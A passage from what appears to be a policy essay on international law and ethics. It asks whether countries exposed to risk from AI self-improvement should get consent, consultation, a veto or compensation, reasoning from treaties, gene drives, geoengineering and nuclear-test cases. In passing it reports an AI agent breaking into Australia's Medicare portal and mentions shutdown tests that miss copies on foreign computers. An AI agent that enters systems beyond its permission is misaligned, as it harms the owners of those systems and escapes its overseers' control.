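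A single objection would have been enough to block the listing, though several countries have usually objected together. In June 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada dropped its opposition the following year and later banned asbestos at home, but the other objectors could still block the listing. In 2017, a handful of countries did so against the advice of the convention's scientific committee. Arthur Frank of Drexel University called this "the tyranny of the minority", according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

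The most recent debate on chrysotile took place in Geneva on 7 May 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 countries and the European Union as supporters, including Iran, one of the original objectors. Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus and India were opposed. Russia and Kyrgyzstan claimed there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. India, Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Belarus was a new objector, having only just joined the convention. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting. It had already been on the agenda for about 20 years, longer than any other chemical the committee has recommended, according to a daily report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

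Despite the deadlock, any country can still ban asbestos under its own law. But importing countries lose the official guide to its hazards and the exporters' duty to respect a refusal. The Swiss aid organization Solidar Suisse and some trade unions told the 2025 meeting that the asbestos lobby presents the failure to list chrysotile as proof that people can use it safely.

In 2023, 14 countries, originally led by Switzerland, Mali and Australia, tried to get around the objectors by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the parties had failed to list. Countries that ratified the change would have applied the consent procedure to these chemicals among themselves. An amendment to the convention itself can pass with three-quarters of the votes, but the proposal narrowly fell short. *UN Convention Defiled*, an account by a campaign group, the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, reports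 that the chrysotile objectors and 15 other countries voted against it. The United States, attending as an observer, spoke against the change and warned of "a troubling precedent". At the 2025 meeting, Kazakhstan proposed letting the conference drop an item left unfinished after three ordinary meetings, which would have allowed objectors to end a debate by waiting. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

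The parties do sometimes reach consensus. At the same meeting, they listed strong formulations of fenthion, a pesticide that African countries spray on quelea, birds that eat grain crops. The few earlier objectors had feared for their food supply. Allan and colleagues report that one experienced observer wondered whether technical help with other ways to control the birds had changed their minds. Objectors with a practical problem may agree to a listing if they get help solving it, but chrysotile producers have less to gain from such help because listing threatens their sales.

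If governments drew up a shared list of AI systems that needed foreign consent, and could add to it only by consensus, the United States or China could keep its own companies' systems off the list. The Basel Convention has a better rule for exposed states. It covers waste on its own list and also waste that the exporting, importing or transit country defines as hazardous in its national law, so a country worried about a new kind of waste doesn't have to convince the exporters first. But if only the importing country considers the waste hazardous, the duties of the exporter and the exporting country pass to the importer and its government.

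### Refusing an import and refusing exposure

All three treaties let a state control its own territory, but not an activity inside another country. Under the Basel Convention, for example, the countries of export, import and transit must all agree to a shipment of solvents. If the incinerator that burns the solvents stands two kilometres upwind of a fourth country's border, that country has no vote, even though the smoke will cross into it. It can ask for copies of the notices and replies to go to the secretariat, and the parties must warn it if an accident puts it at risk. For anything more, it needs a different rule, such as the Espoo Convention's right to consultation.

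Prior informed consent would work well for some uses of AI. A country can refuse to let a company sell access to a model. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. A country can also ban a model from its hospitals or forbid anyone to run a copy on local computers. People can evade such bans by hiding their location or downloading a model whose developer has published it, but the bans would keep the model out of most official and commercial use.

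The long deadlines would also do less damage here than in an Espoo-style procedure, because a developer that only had to wait before selling in one country could continue its research and sell elsewhere. AI task length would grow about 4.7-fold during the Cartagena Protocol's 270 days if it doubled every four months, but the delay would mainly hurt the refusing country's own businesses and patients. Governments can therefore accept a right to refuse imports fairly easily.

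Being able to refuse a data centre gives a country more control, because part of the work would take place on its territory. It could allow the data centre on condition that no one uses it for AI self-improvement, or that inspectors can see what runs there. By agreeing, it would become a host state for that part of the work. If it refused, the developer could build elsewhere, and the country would be as exposed as before.

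The Medicare break-in shows that refusing imports does not cover AI systems that reach a country over the internet. OpenAI's agent reached the Australian portal that way without anyone importing it, and it could still have got in if Australia had banned every OpenAI product the year before. The government could have cut the portal off from foreign networks, but that would have been a defence against exposure rather than a right to refuse it, and it would have shut out legitimate users abroad.

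Other routes to harm are even harder to block at a border. Someone infected abroad with an engineered pathogen can board a plane, and a shift in power between states can harm a country without anything crossing its border. A country that refused advanced AI might even be worse off, because it would still face systems built abroad but lack the defensive tools that other countries had bought. If many countries refused together, or a market as large as the European Union did, the developer might change its plans. But that would be economic pressure, and the developer could still choose to do without their business.

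### Gene drives

Gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, raise the same difficulty outside computing. An animal normally passes on one of its two copies of a gene to each of its young, so a change in one copy reaches about half of them. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the young inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. If the mosquitoes spread as intended, a release in one country could change the mosquitoes in neighbouring countries.

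Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country can refuse a shipment of these mosquitoes, but its rights are less clear if they fly across the border. Advance informed agreement applies only to intentional movement between countries. Once a release has occurred that may cause an unintentional movement likely to do significant harm, the host state must notify the countries that may be affected as soon as it knows, and must consult them on how to respond.

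Arguably, the neighbours' consent is required anyway. A developer that wants to suppress malaria across a region intends the mosquitoes to cross borders, so the crossing is hardly unintentional. If so, each neighbour that has joined the protocol has a veto. But the Convention on Biological Diversity text defines an exporter as someone who "arranges for" an organism to be exported, which describes a shipment better than mosquitoes flying across a border. Governments have not had to settle the question, because by 2025 nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. A similar argument could arise over AI agents, because a developer that gives its agents open internet access knows that they can reach computers abroad, even if it doesn't want them to break in.

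In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty to which the protocol belongs, discussed gene drives at Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt. Campaigners wanted a moratorium. The parties instead called on governments to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures to manage the risks. They also said that, where appropriate, the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected should be sought or obtained. The decision did not require the consent of neighbouring states. It is not binding, and phrases such as "where appropriate" leave much to national law. The United States is not a party to the convention.

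In practice, the host state's consent has mattered most. Target Malaria, an international research project, sought the agreement of the village of Bana in Burkina Faso before it released modified mosquitoes there in 2019. They were sterile males without a gene drive, released as a first step towards later work. In August 2025, the government of Burkina Faso halted the project. It could do so because the work was on its territory, but it could not have halted a release across the border in Ghana.

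### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet. The most discussed method is spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere, where winds would carry them around the world. Sadat notes in *Challenges in Governing Solar Radiation Management (SRM) through Principle of No-Harm* that this could reduce overall warming and some of its dangers, but would probably move other environmental risks from one region to another. Some countries could gain while others lost, and no country could keep the particles out.

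No treaty deals specifically with spraying particles into the stratosphere, so Sadat relies on the no-harm rule. He argues that spraying will by its nature have effects across borders, and treats this as a breach. But the rule prohibits only significant harm, so cross-border effects alone do not breach it. He is more convincing when he derives from the rule the usual duties to assess and consult, and a duty to monitor for effects that may take years to appear. These duties would give exposed states a good deal of information, but would not let any of them stop the spraying.

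At a meeting in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting. The decision is not binding, although some people call it a moratorium, and other countries' consent is not among its conditions. If scientists and governments satisfied those conditions, a state that still objected would have no further claim under the decision.

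The best-known planned experiment, Harvard University's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment), ended without releasing any particles. The researchers wanted to release up to about two kilograms of material such as chalk dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February of that year, the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups objected in a joint letter. They complained that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish authorities or the Swedish public. They also considered the technology too dangerous to develop.

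The Saami Council had no legal power to stop the flight. But the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The flight was physically harmless, so the dispute, like the one over AI self-improvement, was mostly about who should decide whether to develop the technology. The objectors succeeded partly because the researchers depended on a particular launch site and had set up a committee whose advice they were prepared to follow. An AI company with its own data centres and much more money at stake would be harder to persuade.

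In 2022, Make Sunsets, a small American company, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from the Mexican state of Baja California without seeking permission. In January 2023, Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments on its territory, and the company moved its launches to Nevada. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate. Even if they had been large enough, Mexico could have prohibited only launches from its own territory and would still have been exposed to the cooling caused by launches elsewhere.

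### French nuclear tests

Australia asked the International Court of Justice for something very close to a right to refuse exposure. From 1966, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland, without asking any other Pacific state for consent. Radioactive particles drifted across the ocean, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to court.

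As well as claiming measurable injury, Australia argued that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, because a state has the right to decide whether its people will be exposed to artificial radiation. France maintained that the amounts were negligible, but on Australia's argument this would not have mattered. Such a right would be much broader than the no-harm rule. It would also be hard to limit, since every country's factories and power stations send traces of pollution abroad.

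In June 1973, the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, did not appear and held more tests that summer and the next. Lawyers then disagreed about whether such interim orders were binding, and the Court did not rule that they were until 2001, in a different case.

The Court never ruled on Australia's claim. In 1974, French leaders announced that the tests of that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. In December, the Court held by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France, and that the dispute had therefore disappeared. France moved its tests underground. When it resumed them in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused, because its earlier judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

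Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, although no court recognized their right to it. France had faced protests, boycotts and a lawsuit. It could also continue its programme underground, so it could stop the atmospheric tests without giving up the bomb. Exposed states may have a better chance of ending a dangerous method if the host state has another way to reach its goal. An AI developer might agree to keep its research agents off the open internet for the same reason, but it would have no comparable substitute for AI self-improvement itself.

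### Whether every exposed state has ever had to agree

No treaty appears to have required the consent of every exposed state for an activity that puts the whole world at risk. The closest precedents come from rivers shared by a few countries. Under a 1972 convention on the Senegal River, Mali, Mauritania and Senegal agreed that none of them would carry out a project likely to change the river noticeably unless all three had approved it, which gave each a veto over work inside the other two. The three states went on to build two large dams, which they own jointly, and they share the water and electricity, so each had a reason to approve the projects. Exposed states have no such share in the AI systems built in San Francisco or Beijing.

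Some governments have preferred to ban an activity outright when its danger reaches everyone. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. A party cannot get around the ban by obtaining its neighbours' consent, and the neighbours cannot use the treaty to block an underground test that stays contained. An AI treaty could similarly forbid developers to run research agents that can reach foreign computers without permission. Inspectors could check compliance without asking more than 190 governments for approval. But a ban binds only the states that accept it. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

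## Why exposed states might be owed a say, and why not

A host state may owe other countries more than governments have agreed to in treaties. Philosophers developed most of the relevant arguments for other cases, such as pollution, voting rights and dangerous driving. Some of these arguments support a right to object and get an answer, while others support giving foreigners a vote or even a veto.

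### The claim of everyone affected

The all-affected principle is the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave it its best-known modern defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that people can't vote on who the voters should be without first knowing who may vote. Countries usually settle this by territory and nationality. Goodin argued that these matter only because people who share them tend to affect one another's interests, and that the entitlement to a say comes from having a stake in the decision. On this view, people abroad with such a stake have the same claim as citizens. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's boats but changes the catch for everyone else. An exposed state needs one more premise, that a developer's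 decision to hand research to AI affects its people. This is easy to accept if the resulting systems could reach its networks or endanger lives there.

Deciding who counts as affected is harder. If a government must choose which of two valleys to flood, who is actually affected depends on its choice, so nobody could list the voters beforehand. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, criticizes Goodin but agrees with him that the only coherent solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. This wider version also suits AI self-improvement better, because under the narrower one, people abroad whom a training run might have killed would have no claim if it went well.

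The wider version would extend a say much further than most people would accept. A village that builds a road could have spent the money on mosquito nets for another country, so people in that country have an interest in the village's budget. Goodin accepted that, in principle, nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything, and then looked for a workable approximation. Lagerspetz objects that a principle with no boundaries in the ideal case can't show where to draw them in practice. If the whole world cannot vote on the road, it doesn't follow that the nation should decide instead of the village.

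The political philosopher Anna Stilz makes a different objection in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024). She borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. The woman's choice will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. Stilz thinks the same can be true of organizations. In 2016, Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, many of whom must have cared a great deal, but it didn't have to let them vote on admissions. An AI company could argue that it likewise doesn't have to give a vote on its research to everyone the research affects.

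One reply is to count only the most important interests. Mark Warren, another contributor to the Fung and Gray collection, limits the principle to people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, and he gives people a stronger claim to a say the more they are affected. Stilz answers that marrying the person one loves is surely such an interest, so the suitors would still have a claim to a say.

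The principle works better if it is limited to grave or irreversible harm. The woman's choice may disappoint the suitors, but it doesn't endanger them, and a right to run one's own life does not include a right to put other people's lives at risk. Stilz accepts that a self-governing people may not make decisions that significantly harm others. With this limit, foreigners could claim a say over research that could kill them, but not over Harvard's admissions or an AI company's prices. However, the argument then rests mainly on the danger and very little on being affected. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments for global democracy leave it unclear what is wrong with being affected.

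Another reply is to include everyone but give more votes to those with more at stake. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal would greatly benefit a different person and slightly inconvenience the other two. With equal votes, all three fail two to one, but with votes weighted by stakes, all three pass and each person gets what matters most to them.

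Weighting votes by stake would do little to keep a host state from being outvoted if the danger is human extinction. A Kenyan would have as much to lose as a Californian, even one who owns shares in the company. The weighting would therefore come close to one vote per person, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. For lesser harms, somebody would have to measure the stakes, and Goodin, in his own chapter of the Fung and Gray collection, warns that people would exaggerate theirs to gain votes. He prefers equal votes in a world body that decides many kinds of issue, because differences in stakes should even out over time. They might never even out in a body that dealt only with AI.

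A vote may not help the people it is meant to protect. Stilz gives the example of Peruvian factories whose smoke blows into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, and nearly all the Peruvians wanted to protect jobs, the Bolivians would lose. They might do better with a regulatory commission that let them present their case and appeal, even without a vote.

Stilz defines the all-affected principle as a right to take part in the decision. She leaves out weaker rights, such as a chance to plead one's case, because a kind monarch could grant those to subjects who had no power over him. But under nearly every moral theory, decision-makers must consider the people they may seriously harm, and a host state can hardly consider a foreign hospital network's weak points without asking about them. Exposed states' claims to notice, consultation and a written answer can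 therefore rest on this much less controversial duty, and only a claim to a vote or a veto needs the all-affected principle.

### Exposing people to risk without asking them

A more direct argument is that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk without their consent or a strong justification. A developer whose AI system might kill people in other countries exposes them to such a risk without their consent. Unless it can give them a strong justification, it wrongs them even if no one is harmed.

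Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never turns into harm can wrong anyone. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun only clicks, and the stranger never finds out. Smith, drawing on Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", calls such a case a pure risk. A bystander could have used force to stop the man, and a court could punish him afterwards. A right not to be harmed can't explain this, because the stranger suffered no harm, so people plausibly also have a right against some risks. If they do, an exposed state can object to a training run before anyone gets hurt.

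Munthe (1997) describes a case of this kind between countries. Swedes and Danes had chosen to run certain risks themselves, but citizens of other Baltic states had to bear an extra risk they hadn't asked for. A democratic decision in Sweden does not mean that people in Estonia have consented.

The usual objection is that a right against risk would forbid ordinary life. Anyone who makes toast slightly increases the chance that a neighbour will die in a fire, and any airliner could crash into someone's house. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two replies, that only risks above some threshold violate the right, or that people may take smaller risks but must pay compensation. He finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems to succeed unless someone can explain where the threshold should be.

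T. M. Scanlon's contractualism partly explains this. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People on the ground can't reasonably demand an end to aviation, because a ban would be too great a burden, but they can demand that airlines take proper care. Their case for a ban is weaker still because most of them also benefit from aviation. Drivers similarly endanger one another, and each gets to use the roads in return.

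Drivers impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits of driving, but an exposed state with no AI industry imposes no similar risk on the host state and may receive little of the gain from AI self-improvement. A road accident kills a few people and others can learn from it, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn. The size of the risk, its permanence and the lack of shared benefit are good reasons to treat the cases differently. They don't set a precise threshold for when an exposed state is owed a say, though, and a country that buys cheap AI services from the host state shares some of the benefit.

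Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by the harm that results. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second view. Suppose everyone in the world faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If the cause is a drug with a rare side effect, about 800,000 people will almost certainly die. If the cause is an AI catastrophe that kills either everyone or no one, probably no one will die. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so anyone who judges only by prospects must treat them alike. If the resulting harm matters, the drug will almost certainly give some people a strong complaint, while the AI system probably won't. But if the catastrophe does happen, there will be no chance of putting things right.

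### Comparing the danger with risks that governments limit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts often measure a danger in expected deaths, the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

British safety regulators have long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as the most that an industrial site may impose on any member of the public. They regard a chance below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The table applies these limits to a hypothetical AI programme that might kill everyone in a given year.

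| Annual chance that everyone dies | Each person's risk compared with the British limit | Expected deaths in a country of 10 million | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the limit | 10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | One-tenth of the limit | 100 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | One-hundredth of the limit | 10 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | Far below the limit | 0.01 | 8 |

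Suppose an oil refinery exposes each of its 5,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of death. Each neighbour runs the same risk as each person in the table's second row, but the refinery's expected toll is one death every 20 years, compared with 80,000 a year for the AI programme. Regulators take the number of possible deaths into account. The British guidance treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its annual chance is above 1 in 5,000, or 0.01 expected deaths a year for an accident that kills 50. By the same arithmetic, an accident that killed 8 billion people would be intolerable above 1 in 800 billion. The guidance was not designed for such cases, and nobody could measure so small a probability, but the calculation shows how strict ordinary standards become when applied to the whole population.

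*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a halt to the most advanced AI development, reports that many people see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction. The figure covers all future AI and is not tied to a date. Spread evenly over 50 years, it comes to 1 in 500 a year, or 20 times the British limit. If one company's programme accounted for a hundredth of that, each person's annual risk from it would be 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit but still means 160,000 expected deaths a year worldwide.

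These probabilities are opinions, and nobody can test them the way engineers test a valve. A critic who puts the danger at 1 in a billion would see little for governments to discuss. But a host state would have to be very confident in that figure to ignore the danger, since even a chance of 1 in a million means 8,000 expected deaths a year. A US government that considered only its own citizens would count about 4% of those deaths.

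### Governments as trustees for outsiders

The international lawyer Benvenisti (2011), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, thinks that governments must consider the other 96%. He reasons that a government's decisions increasingly affect people who have no vote in its country, and that anyone with power over others should have to account to them for using it. He concludes that governments hold their power in trust for humanity as well as for their own citizens, and must take effects abroad into account even where no treaty requires it. In the full article, published in 2013, he compared the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. Sovereignty today is more like owning a flat in a crowded building, where what one owner does can easily affect the others.

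Empires used the idea of trusteeship to justify ruling other peoples. According to a short account in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti's version gives no state a right to intervene in another. Instead, the host state invites foreigners to speak in its own decision-making, which is also expected to make its decisions better informed. This might well be true of AI, because the Australian government knows more than a developer in San Francisco about what would happen if the Medicare portal failed.

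Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, points out that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 climate opinion. The Court was discussing fairness between generations, so it did not endorse the whole trusteeship theory. The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't settle how much weight foreigners' interests should get. An ordinary trustee must put the beneficiaries first, but Benvenisti asks governments only to take outsiders into account. A host state could therefore hear every objection, reject them all and claim to have done its duty. Requiring written reasons would at least expose a government that had not seriously considered the objections.

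### The domestic mandate

Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, also told the Security Council that the United States rejects global control of AI. He said that Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and told other governments to do the same for their own people, Anews reported. The underlying argument is that a government gets its authority from its citizens, who can vote it out if it governs badly. Foreigners never gave it that authority and cannot take it away. American officials should therefore answer to Americans, and foreign governments should have no power over American law.

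A stronger version of the argument draws on Stilz's work on self-determination. She holds that people govern themselves when they share a commitment to their political institutions, and that giving everyone a vote is not enough. She imagines the United States annexing its occupation zone in Germany after 1945, following a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes. The far more numerous Americans would have won, but the annexation would still have been illegitimate. By the same reasoning, a worldwide majority would not gain the authority to order one country to stop its research just by letting that country's citizens vote.

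But voters can authorize their government to take risks only on their own behalf. If a town votes to build a chemical plant, the vote may bind the residents who opposed it, but it can't waive the rights of people in the town downstream. Kratsios's advice to other countries also assumes that each can protect its people through its own laws, but a ban on OpenAI's products would not have kept the company's agent out of the Medicare portal. The argument would be stronger if Congress had voted on AI self-improvement, but so far the companies have made most of the decisions.

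The domestic mandate therefore counts heavily against letting foreign governments rewrite American law, but much less against a duty to inform them, consult them and give them reasons. Congress could even create that duty itself. The hard question is who should judge whether a risk is serious enough to override self-government. A host state judging alone can approve its own conduct, while letting each exposed state judge for itself would allow any of them to end a policy that the host state's voters chose. Stilz's suggestion of courts and regulatory commissions avoids both problems, provided host states accept their authority.

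### Whether governments can speak for those at risk

The people who might die have the strongest moral claim to a say, and their governments can make that claim only as their representatives. Some governments represent their people badly. A dictator might withdraw an objection in return for a data centre or a loan, or object only to obtain surveillance technology. But if host states heard only from democracies, people in every other country would lose their main way to be heard, and host states would also decide which countries counted as democracies. A better remedy is to let people speak for themselves as well, as the Espoo Convention does by opening environmental impact assessments to the public across the border.

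Differences in population matter less for consultation than for voting. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion. If each country had one vote, a Tuvaluan would have about 140,000 times as much voting power as an Indian. If votes followed population, India and China together would have more than a third of them, and China is a host state. When a country only submits an objection, the host state can judge it on its merits. If a country discovers that a shutdown test left out copies on foreign computers, the discovery is just as useful whether the country is small or large.

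Extinction would also prevent the lives of future people, who can't object at all. Lagerspetz argues that the all-affected principle doesn't cover them because they can't take part in today's decisions or choose anyone to represent them. Someone could still speak for their interests, but he regards this as a way to improve decisions, not as something they have a right to. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, claims that people today can't affect those who will live several generations from now. One way to understand this is that today's policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. A later person could hardly complain that a different policy would have been better for them, since they would never have existed under it. This doesn't make extinction acceptable, but it suggests that the reasons to care about future people are not the kind that a vote protects. Exposed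 states also have no special right to speak for future people, since a host state's citizens will have descendants too.

### Who gains, who loses and what delay costs

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that the countries that develop AI will capture most of its benefits, while many of its harms will fall more heavily on poorer countries. Much of the developing world depends on cheap labour for income. A company that now pays people abroad to do telephone sales or computer support could automate the work at home instead. The poorer country would lose export income, and the gains would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers.

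Poorer countries may also have weaker defences. Abungu and colleagues point to fragile institutions, frequent armed conflict and high trust in technology. They cite Myanmar, where internet access rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to roughly 44% by 2020. People gained access to information and new ways to earn a living, but online platforms also spread hate speech that made ethnic violence worse. The paper is a forecast about highly capable AI in general. If AI self-improvement brings such systems sooner, these countries will have less time to prepare.

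Developing countries could also gain a great deal from AI. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet access and skills, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The International Monetary Fund made a more modest estimate, that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over ten years. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, told the UN that AI could widen access to knowledge if countries governed it well, but could otherwise deepen inequality.

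A host state might argue that countries which benefit from its research have no right to complain about the risk. Nozick answered this kind of argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. You've enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part, so you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. Likewise, an exposed state owes nothing for medicines it didn't ask the host state to invent. The benefits do weaken its complaint, because a risk is easier to justify if it also brings a cure for malaria.

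Delaying AI self-improvement can also lead to deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. Suppose AI self-improvement would bring forward a treatment that prevents a third of these deaths, and an exposed state's objection holds back the treatment by six months. About 100,000 more people would die. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by at least 1 in 80,000 to save as many expected lives. It might well do that if outside evaluators found a serious fault in the shutdown procedure, but not if the objecting state only wanted a trade concession.

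Most of those 100,000 people would live in other exposed states, and the objecting state wouldn't have asked for their consent either. It is therefore hard to justify a veto for one country on grounds of consent, since the veto could also lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it. A right to be heard avoids this problem, because the host state can hear both from countries with high rates of malaria that want the research to go faster and from countries that want it delayed.

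If exposed states won a right to delay the work, they might owe compensation for using it. Nozick thought that society may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, even if that person would never have had an accident, but must compensate them for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. He saw no such duty towards someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that is not an ordinary part of anyone's life. AI self-improvement falls between the two. A company has little claim to compensation if it must wait while evaluators check for an obvious danger, but a stronger claim if the delay is based on a vague suspicion.

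### Payment instead of permission

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect what belongs to someone. Under a property rule, others may take it only with the owner's consent and at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or damage it if they pay a price set by a court. Requiring an exposed state's consent before a training run would protect its safety by a property rule. Under a liability rule, the run could go ahead without that consent, but victims would be compensated if it harmed them.

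The liability rule prevents any one country from holding out for more. Suppose a run would be worth $100 billion and cause $10 billion in expected harm abroad. If each of 190 governments demanded $1 billion for its consent, the total price would be $190 billion and the run wouldn't happen, even though its benefits are ten times its expected harm. A court could instead set compensation at $10 billion. Goodin also fell back on compensation, under a globally agreed body of law, once he accepted that the whole world couldn't vote on everything. Endörfer, writing about contractualism, sees compensation as a likely part of any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and allowing them.

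Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object, or from whose territory someone else launches it, must pay for the damage it does on the ground, and the victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, of which it claimed about 6 million. Although nobody doubted whose satellite it was, the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay only 3 million, about a fifth of Canada's costs, and did not admit liability.

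An AI convention modelled on the space liability convention would make the host state pay for damage even if it had supervised the developer carefully. That would be better for exposed states than the no-harm rule, which requires only due diligence. But satellite debris is easier to trace than an AI agent that has passed through computers in several countries. The space convention also covers only deaths, injuries and damage to property. Under the same definition, a country would probably get nothing if an agent copied its files or if it lost power to a rival.

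In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for models in compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Useful features include liability without proof of fault, shared compensation funds, and a rule that makes one party pay so that victims don't have to work out which of many companies was responsible. Private insurance works best where victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to count, and some insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. After a nuclear accident, a government may have to pay whatever the insurers can't. Tran does not propose a treaty, because states racing to develop AI are unlikely to accept binding liability, and notes that no single state could remedy the worst harms.

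Payment also gives a company too little reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds what it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is $500 million. If money were its only concern, it would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. A guarantee from the host state would help, but $50 trillion is more than the United States produces in a year.

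No amount of money can make up for irreversible harm. The dead can't receive compensation, and extinction would leave no one to pay, make a claim or hear the case. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. On that view, a developer can't justify a risk of global catastrophe by promising to pay afterwards. Liability suits a case like the Medicare break-in much better, because Australia could calculate the repair costs and OpenAI could afford them.

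A company could instead pay exposed states in advance for bearing the risk. If each life is valued at a modest $1 million, the company would owe $8 billion for a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 8 billion people. For a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would owe $8 trillion, far more than any company could pay. To set a price, the two sides would have to agree on the probability, which is what they disagree about most.

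## Whether a veto would be unworkable, and which rules stop short of one

A veto would let a country exposed to the risk block a training run it thought too dangerous, without anyone having to agree on a price or on the probability of disaster. The Lac Lanoux tribunal found no such right in customary international law, but governments could create one by treaty. The usual objection is that a veto would not work, however strong the moral case for it.

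### The case against a veto

If every state must agree to a training run, any one of them can stop it, even if the other 192 members of the United Nations approve. The government that refuses may have no better judgment or knowledge of AI than the others. Its officials may have misread the proposal, or its president may want to look tough before an election.

When many states must agree, unanimity is unlikely even if each is almost always willing. If each state independently agrees with probability *p*, the chance that *N* states all agree is *p* to the power *N*. The table shows how quickly that chance falls as the number of states grows.

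| Chance that each state agrees | All of 2 agree | All of 5 agree | All of 20 agree | All of 193 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% | 0.005% |
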